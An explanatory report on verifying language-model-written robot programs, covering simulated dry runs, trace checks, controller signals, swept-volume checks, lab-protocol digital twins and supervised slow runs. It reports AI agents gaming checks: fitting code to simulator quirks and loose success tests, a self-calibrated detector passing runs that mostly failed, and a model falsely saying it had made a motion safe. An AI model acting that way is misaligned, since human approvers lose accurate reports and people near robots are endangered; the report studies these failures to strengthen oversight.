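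A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is enough to choose between policies, but it doesn't give the real success rate of any of them. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real trials and in 50%, 70% and 90% of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, but every simulated figure is 30 points too high. A video-based simulation of Google's Gemini Robotics policies captured their relative performance well but underestimated how often they succeeded.

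Simulated scores are closer to real ones when the scene is built more carefully. For one two-armed robot, scores from a standard method were off by 17.5 points on average, and a careful reconstruction of the scene cut the error to 7 points. That comparison covered only ten combinations of task and policy.

Even if a program's success rate in simulation exactly matches its rate on the real robot, an approver can't tell whether the next run will work. A program that succeeds 90% of the time in both may fail on different layouts in each. Some simulations also give different results when rerun. In a study of automated policy improvement that Li and colleagues cite, researchers reran 100 simulated episodes with the same random seeds. The total number of successes stayed the same, but 22 episodes changed outcome. Those changes can be ignored when ranking policies, but they matter to someone who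 approved a program after watching one of those 22 episodes.

### When a model has revised the code until the dry run passed

A coding agent can run the cup program in a simulator and revise the code after each failure until both cups land in the box. This may fix the low sweep, if one of the runs includes a retry next to the other cup. It won't fix the 40-newton grip, because an ordinary simulated cup can't buckle. Every program that reaches the approver this way has passed in simulation, so a pass no longer separates good programs from bad ones. The remaining faults are mostly ones the simulator can't show.

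The agent may also adapt the program to the simulator's errors. If the simulated table is 2 centimetres lower than the real one, an agent that keeps lowering the gripper for a firmer grip could settle on a height that drives the real fingers into the table. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that coding agents typically treat a simulator as a complete and authoritative description of the task. They may then exploit its contact behaviour or numerical quirks.

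*RESET* tested how much simulator errors matter by putting one error at a time into a rebuilt scene, letting the agent practise there, and running the resulting program in the correct scene, which was also simulated. Most programs still worked. Success rates were 100% for a task with a mug and a box, whichever faulty scene the agent had practised in, and 98% to 100% for block towers. The agents had often rewritten positions relative to what the robot perceives, such as measuring grasp height from an object's rim, and those revisions still worked in the correct scene.

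Two tasks were exceptions. Enlarged objects made it impossible to put an apple in a bowl in the practice scene, so that program stayed at its starting 78%, compared with 100% after practice in the correct scene. Results for stacking cups varied more:

| Where the agent practised | Success in the correct scene afterwards |
|---|---|
| No practice (first draft) | 18% |
| Correct scene | 96% |
| Table 2 cm too low, three runs | 18%, 20%, 18% |
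| Objects 10% too large, three runs | 18%, 98%, 98% |
| Objects 20% too large, three runs | 8%, 82%, 100% |

With the table too low, the first draft happened to release the cups at the right height. It passed 98% of its practice runs, so the agent found nothing to fix and kept it. The program suited the error by accident, not because the agent had fitted it. In the run that ended at 8%, the agent may have actually fitted the program to the error, since the program finished worse than it started. But that drop is only five successes across 50 test layouts and could be chance.

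To test a safeguard, the developers also replayed the recorded demonstration in the rebuilt scene and checked whether the simulated objects moved as the real ones had. This check flagged 13 of the 16 errors in shape or position that broke a working program, including every lowered table. It couldn't detect when an object had three times the correct mass, an error that broke two programs.

An agent can also fit its code to the success test. When *RESET* used a loosely worded test for putting a carton on a box, a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100%, but the same program scored 0% on a stricter test taken from the demonstration.

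Tests that agents write for themselves can be worse. Li and colleagues describe an agent that calibrated its own success detector on 16 simulated runs. The detector then marked 699 later runs as successful, but 91% of them had failed.

Choosing the best of many versions inflates its score even when the simulator and the test are perfect. Suppose 27 versions of a program all succeed half the time, and a developer tests each in 100 runs. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of the 27 will typically score around 60%, about two standard errors too high. Li and colleagues cite a study that found the score of the best of 27 was overstated by 9.8 points.

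Testing on new layouts reveals this kind of inflation. The agents in *ReSkill* developed programs on only eight similar layouts per task, and their revisions repeatedly improved results on those eight but not on others. For such tasks, the developers accepted a revision only if it also improved results on a separate set of layouts.

Finding the simulator's own errors takes a run on the real robot, because testing new layouts in the same simulator can't expose them. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), the program runs on the robot after each round of revision, and any discrepancy is fed back into the simulation before the next round. In an example from *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a simulated comparison can suggest a path around an obstruction, and a test on the real robot then settles whether the grasp is reliable.

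### Numbers to publish beside a preview

Li and colleagues argue that developers should report how many accepted runs really failed, according to an independent check of a random sample. For a preview, that means the share of clean dry runs that failed on the real robot. Developers who publish previews could put it next to a few other numbers:

- The counts behind the share, and how many real trials succeeded overall. "4 of 77 clean runs failed" means more beside "7 of all 80 runs failed".
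- How many of the real failures the dry run caught.
- How many versions the model tried before one passed, and whether the last test used layouts that the model had never practised on.
- What decided that a run had succeeded (a person, a rule in the simulator, a test the model wrote itself), and how often it was wrong.
- The robot, the tasks and the date. In one example that Li and colleagues cite, a learned policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 after the laboratory had been reorganised.

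Collecting these numbers takes robot time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of programs with clean dry runs fail on the real robot, a developer would need to run 59 of them there without a failure. Few developers will do that for every kind of task, but even ten paired trials would reveal a gap as large as the humanoid's.

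## Which other checks can catch what the viewer misses?

Trace checks can catch some of what the viewer misses. They run on the same dry run that the approver watches, but they cover every recorded state and measure things that people judge badly by eye, such as how fast a link is moving. In a small user study, people with both trace checks and a simulation produced programs with fewer flagged faults than people with only the simulation. However, the checks also depend on the simulated scene, so a crushed cup or a wrong position may show up only in a slow run on the real robot, with someone ready to stop it.

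### Five checks on one trace

*RoboCritics* describes a web interface for programming a UR3e, a small robot arm. GPT-4o writes a program from the user's request, information about the scene and a list of primitives. The user switches on any of five checks, called critics, and runs the program in simulation. Each critic reads the execution trace and returns OK, Warning or Error, with an explanation and a hint. A "Fix" button sends that message to the model, which rewrites the program.

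| Check | What it computes | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space usage | The smallest convex shape around every position the links pass through | It fills more than half of the allowed workspace | It extends beyond the allowed workspace |
| Collision | The distance between the gripper and each object, using boxes aligned with the room's axes | The distance is below a safety margin | The gripper and an object overlap |
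| Joint speed | The speed of a reference point on each link | Above the recommended speed | Above the robot's maximum |
| Gripper pose | A score that rises when the gripper moves fast in the direction its fingers point ("spearing") | Above a first threshold | Above a higher one |
| Pinch points | The distance between pairs of links | Below an outer limit | Below an inner limit, where the links could trap a hand |

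The joint-speed check shows how little code such a check needs:

1. Set the flag to OK.
2. Take the second state in the trace and find the time since the previous one, Δt = (t_k − t_(k−1)) / 1000, which converts milliseconds to seconds.
3. For each link, use forward kinematics to find where its reference point was in both states, p_(k−1) and p_k.
4. Compute the speed, v = ‖p_k − p_(k−1)‖ / Δt, which is the distance between the two points divided by the time.
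5. If v is above the maximum, return Error and stop. If it is only above the recommended speed, change the flag to Warning and continue.
6. Repeat for the remaining states, then return the flag.

Suppose the gripper's reference point moves 40 millimetres between two states 33 milliseconds apart. Its speed is 0.040 / 0.033 ≈ 1.2 metres per second. The recommended maximum in the interface's example message is 1 metre per second, so the check would return a warning, though few viewers could tell 1.2 from 0.9 metres per second by watching an animation.

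Despite its name, the check doesn't measure how fast the joints turn. A joint turning at ω radians per second moves a point r metres from its axis at ωr metres per second. At 2 radians per second, a point half a metre away moves at 1 metre per second, but a point 5 centimetres away moves at 0.1 metres per second. A wrist joint could therefore spin too fast without triggering a warning, especially near a singularity.

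The collision check compares only the gripper with the objects, so it would miss the robot's elbow going through the table. Its aligned boxes also cause false alarms. A 30-centimetre ruler lying diagonally gets a box about 21 centimetres square, and an open container becomes a solid block, so reaching into it would count as a collision.

If a dry run of the cup program includes the retry next to the other cup, the collision check should flag the low sweep, whatever the viewer's angle. But none of the five checks measures grip force, and because the scene is hard-coded, none would detect a misplaced cup. *RoboCritics* suggests adding checks for force limits and for differences between the sensed and simulated scenes.

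### Rules in the prompt or checks on the trace?

A simpler approach would be to give the model the rules and ask it to review its own program. *RoboCritics* compares this approach with external checks on three tasks, with up to five attempts each. With the rules in the prompt, the model could stop once it reported that the program was complete. With the external checks, the five checks ran on the trace of each attempt and the model received their messages. Each check then scored the program 2 for OK, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error, for a total out of 10.

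| Task | Rules in the prompt | Checks on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5, after 2 attempts | 8, after 5 attempts |
| Sorting | 8, after 3 attempts | 8, after 5 attempts |
| Preparing breakfast | 6, after 2 attempts | 7, after 5 attempts |
| Average | 6.3, after 2.3 attempts | 7.7, after 5 attempts |

With the rules in the prompt, the model often described a program as safe when it still had collisions or excessive speeds. In one case it wrote that it had reduced the speed "to enhance safety", but the motion was still unsafe, so the explanation would have misled an approver who relied on it.

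The average difference of 1.4 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table shows only one score per task and approach, and the two approaches tied on sorting. The programs in the trace-check group also went through more than twice as many attempts, so some of their advantage may come from extra revision. But stopping early is partly the fault being tested, since the model stopped because it wrongly believed it had finished. Neither approach fixed the pinch points, partly because the model had few ways to change the arm's pose with the available primitives.

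### What 18 people did with the checks

The user study in *RoboCritics* tests whether the checks help someone who already has a preview. All 18 participants, aged 19 to 68, used the same interface and simulation, and half also had the checks and the Fix button. Everyone had a ten-minute tutorial and up to ten minutes for each of three tasks.

| Task | Average score with checks | Average score without | p-value |
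|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling (easy) | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting (medium) | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast (hard) | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

The differences on the first two tasks are significant at the usual 0.05 level, but not at the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for testing three tasks would set. The difference is largest on the hardest task, but scores there varied so much that the gap could easily be due to chance. Reported workload and usability did not differ significantly.

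The group without checks lost an average of 4.44 points on the easiest task. Each check deducts at most 2 points, so on average more than two of the five checks must have flagged a fault in each program. This is the most direct evidence that people who can watch a simulation still leave faults that software would find. However, they may have seen some of these faults and not minded. One participant ignored joint speed because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier.

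The study's biggest weakness is that it scored programs on the same five checks that only one group could see. The results show that people can use the checks to get programs to pass them, but not that those programs were safer in ways the checks don't measure. The score also ignores whether the robot did the task, so a program that left the arm still would pass nearly every check.

Some participants trusted the fixes too readily. One said they "didn't really analyze it" and would click the buttons again if a fix failed. Another found that a fix avoided a collision by leaving the arm stuck, when the obvious solution was to go over the object. When the speed check gave a warning, the model kept adjusting the number in a "reduce speed" call until the warning stopped, instead of trying a different motion. A pass after several such fixes is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

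A fairer test would score the programs on an independent measure, such as collisions on the real robot or planted faults that none of the checks was designed to find. The study could do little of this because gripper problems kept participants from fully seeing their programs run on the real arm.

### Faults that the controller reports

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the checks used signals from the robot maker's control software as well as the robot's motion. The researchers' software kept screenshots as documentation and for a person to confirm the result, but didn't use them to detect faults. The table lists the three faults from that study, with a guess at what someone watching the simulation would have noticed.

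| Fault | Signal that exposed it | What a viewer would probably have seen |
|---|---|---|
| The release height suited a 100-millimetre box but not a 200-millimetre one | The suction was off, but the box hadn't come loose or settled on the pallet | A box that stays on the tool |
| Some targets were out of reach | The run failed on the virtual controller | An arm that stops early for no visible reason |
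| The fifth joint, in the wrist, went out of range | An error from the controller, recorded in the log | Six boxes placed correctly, then a sudden stop |

Someone who watched each run to the end would probably have noticed a problem. The signals also showed the cause, which the model needed to correct the program. In the first case, the software read the box's size from the simulation and raised the release point by the 100-millimetre difference in height.

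The wrist error was harder to trace. Joint readings showed that the programmed "home" pose put the fifth joint, in the wrist, at about 112 degrees, which looks no more alarming in an animation than 80 degrees. The successful program first moved the arm to a pose with that joint near zero, then let the controller choose how to return home.

The release check also shows that the choice of signal matters. The suction output had switched off as commanded, so a check on that signal alone would have passed the program. Zhou and colleagues accepted a placement only if the box had stopped moving with the tool and was near its planned position on the pallet. A check on the cup program should likewise confirm that both cups are in the box, because confirming that line 12 ran would show only that the gripper opened.

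Checks on the program text are still worth running first because they take little effort. A review of ten generated programs flagged four before any simulation, for faults including missing tools, code that wouldn't compile and excessive speed. But in the release-height case, a text review could catch only part of the problem, because it didn't model how the suction tool fits against a box.

### Checking the path that goes to the robot

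The motion in a dry run isn't always the motion that reaches the robot. In *CoEnv*, the software records the simulated arms' joint angles at the end of each primitive and discards the rest. It then fills in the path between those points by changing every joint angle at a steady rate. A viewer who approved the simulated run may therefore have seen a slightly different path, so the software checks the new one:

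1. It divides the new path for one action into small steps.
2. For each arm, it uses forward kinematics to find the space the links pass through during the action. This is the swept volume, V_i for arm i.
3. It allows the action only if no two swept volumes overlap, V_i ∩ V_j = ∅ for every pair of arms.
4. Otherwise it discards the action and plans again from the current state.

No two arms collided in 100 runs on real robots. By the 3/N rule, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%, and the researchers did not test the robots without the collision check for comparison. The check also covers only the arms. Forty of the 100 runs failed, for reasons such as slightly misplaced grasps. The researchers kept a person watching, with barriers and emergency stops, and recommend that others do the same.

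A swept-volume check is stricter than a frame-by-frame comparison because it ignores timing. If one arm leaves a spot just before the other arrives during the same action, their swept volumes still overlap and the check rejects the action. Rejecting a safe action is usually better than missing a collision.

The same idea would work for one arm and a table of objects. In the cup program's retry, a second cup in the path of the low sweep would be inside the swept volume. The software would have to allow the gripper to touch the cup it is picking up, and add a margin around the other objects for the camera's error.

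If this check ran just before each real motion, it would also cover branches that no dry run had reached. The first time a real grasp failed, the software would check the low sweep before the arm moved. But if the software then planned a new path, as *CoEnv* does, the robot would carry out a motion that nobody had previewed. When a person has approved the program, it would be better for the software to stop and ask them.

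### Laboratory protocols

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) built checks for an automated biology laboratory, where a robot arm carries plates of samples between machines. A language model turns a written procedure into a list of robot commands. The laboratory's usual control software then runs these commands on a digital twin, with only the connections to the robots replaced.

The twin reports collisions, except expected ones such as a gripper touching the plate it is picking up. It also casts virtual rays to test whether a plate is where it should be, and reports commands that the arm can't carry out because of its reach or joint limits. Each error stops the run and goes back to the model as an English sentence.

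Six models wrote a protocol for copying and measuring DNA. Five left out the steps that open the machines before the plate is inserted, so the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed lid. Only GPT-5's protocol was correct the first time. The other models needed two or three simulated runs, and two of them fixed only the lid named in the error message, so the next run failed at the next closed lid. All six models are from 2025, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

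Hsu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review its own work without the simulation, on a harder protocol with two plates. It found that both plates would end up in the same machine and moved the first plate to a spare position. This blocked a position the second plate needed, which it found and fixed in the next review. In the last review it approved the protocol, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines and carried some at the wrong angle. This was one model on one protocol, but it agrees with the result from *RoboCritics* that models reviewing their own text found logical problems more easily than geometric ones.

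The simulation missed an error in the protocol from the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The protocol passed every check although it had no step to peel the seal off the plate, and the plate reader can't give correct results with the seal on. A researcher caught the mistake. The simulation doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, and nobody had written a rule about seals. A rule would be easy to add now, but only because someone who knew the experiment noticed the problem. Hsu and colleagues have a researcher review every protocol that passes, partly in case the model changed the science while fixing the robot's motion.

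### The supervised slow run

In a supervised slow run, the program moves the real robot at a limited speed while a person stands ready to stop it. For such runs, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to at most 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. By default, the function must meet the reliability rating performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The controller enforces the limit, so a generated program can't override it, whereas a "reduce speed" call in the program doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within the limit.

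The controller also needs an emergency stop and, under certain conditions, an enabling function. The enabling function is typically a switch that the person holds half-pressed, and the robot stops if they let go or squeeze hard. The part of the standard on robots themselves, also revised by ISO (2025), has new requirements for operating modes. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed modes. The operator chooses a mode with a selector that can lock in each position, or by another restricted means, such as an access code.

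ISO (2025) defines a robot application as the robot system together with the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment, and describes this emphasis as one of the main changes since 2011. It is the most important change for program verification because it means someone has to assess the generated program and the cups as well as the robot. The safety requirements cover functional testing and programming as well as normal operation. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive, according to IBF Solutions. The standard covers factories, warehouses and laboratories but not household robots, so it would not apply to the cup program in a kitchen.

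A speed of 250 millimetres per second isn't slow enough to prevent every accident. If a supervisor takes half a second to react, the gripper travels 125 millimetres before the robot begins to stop. In the cup program's retry, the gripper would hit the other cup after about 100 millimetres, or 0.4 seconds. At 50 millimetres per second, the supervisor would have about 2 seconds. At 250 millimetres per second, the moving arm still has only a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 metre per second, since energy grows with the square of speed.

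A slow run can expose all three faults in the cup program without relying much on the supervisor's visual judgment. This matters because in Rosen's experiment, people watching the real arm with a stop button judged only 60% of the motions correctly.

- **Grip force.** The fingers close with 40 newtons however slowly the arm moves, so the first cup they grasp buckles. The test costs one plastic cup.
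- **Wrong position.** The real camera locates a real cup, so the fingers come down on the rim or close beside it.
- **Low sweep.** The misplaced cup would probably trigger the retry, but the run looks harmless unless that cup comes first in the list.

To make sure the retry runs next to the other cup, the supervisor could pause the robot after line 2 and move the first cup aside. The program would still use the old position, so the first grasp would fail.

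Slow runs don't reveal faults that appear only at higher speeds. A grip that barely holds the dry cup at low speed can drop it when the arm accelerates upwards, and a full cup may spill only at working speed. The program therefore needs another run at full speed, with everyone out of the arm's reach. One clean run is also weak evidence of reliability, because by the formula behind the 3/N rule it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

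### One program, one scene

The approver judges a particular set of motions. Those motions depend on both the program and the positions of the objects, so an approval should apply to one program and one captured scene, and lapse when either changes.

A small change to a program can have large effects. In the two-plate protocol from Hsu and colleagues, fixing one conflict caused another. Rewording a request had similar effects in SHRIMP. So if an approver previews the cup program and then asks the model to reduce the grip force, the new program needs its own preview, even if the model's reply lists only one changed number.

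Changing the scene can matter as much, even if the program stays the same. *CoEnv* collected training data by running verified programs from new starting layouts, recording 200 successful runs for each of two tasks. The code was reusable because it refers to objects by their positions, but each new layout produced different motions, so approving the first run of a task would not have covered the other 199 paths.

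Software can enforce the first half of this rule exactly. It computes a hash of the approved program, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. Before each run it computes the hash again and refuses to start if the two differ. The hash should cover everything else that affects the motion, including:

- the code behind the primitives, since "move_to" can produce a different path after an update;
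- the robot's settings, such as the tool's length and the speed limit;
- the planned path itself, if the motion planner chooses paths at random;
- the thresholds of the trace checks, so that nobody can loosen one and keep the old pass.

New rubber on the gripper's fingers changes the friction but not the hash, so someone has to record physical changes by hand.

Measurements of the scene before the preview and before the run won't match exactly even if nothing moves, because the camera's measurements vary. With the 10-millimetre error assumed earlier, comparing two single images would raise many false alarms. If the errors were independent, averaging ten images before the preview and ten before the run would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 4.5 millimetres. An alarm set at 15 millimetres would then go off for fewer than one in 1,000 cups that hadn't moved, and would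 catch about 99% of cups that had moved 25 millimetres. This check wouldn't reveal a badly calibrated camera.

If the robot clears cups every morning, people asked to approve every run would probably start approving without looking. One approval could instead cover a range of situations, such as up to two cups of a known type anywhere inside a marked rectangle, with nothing else on the table. Software would test the unchanged program on many layouts within that range, with deliberately triggered failures, and show the approver the runs with the smallest clearance. The approval would lapse if the camera detected a third cup, an unknown object or a cup outside the rectangle.
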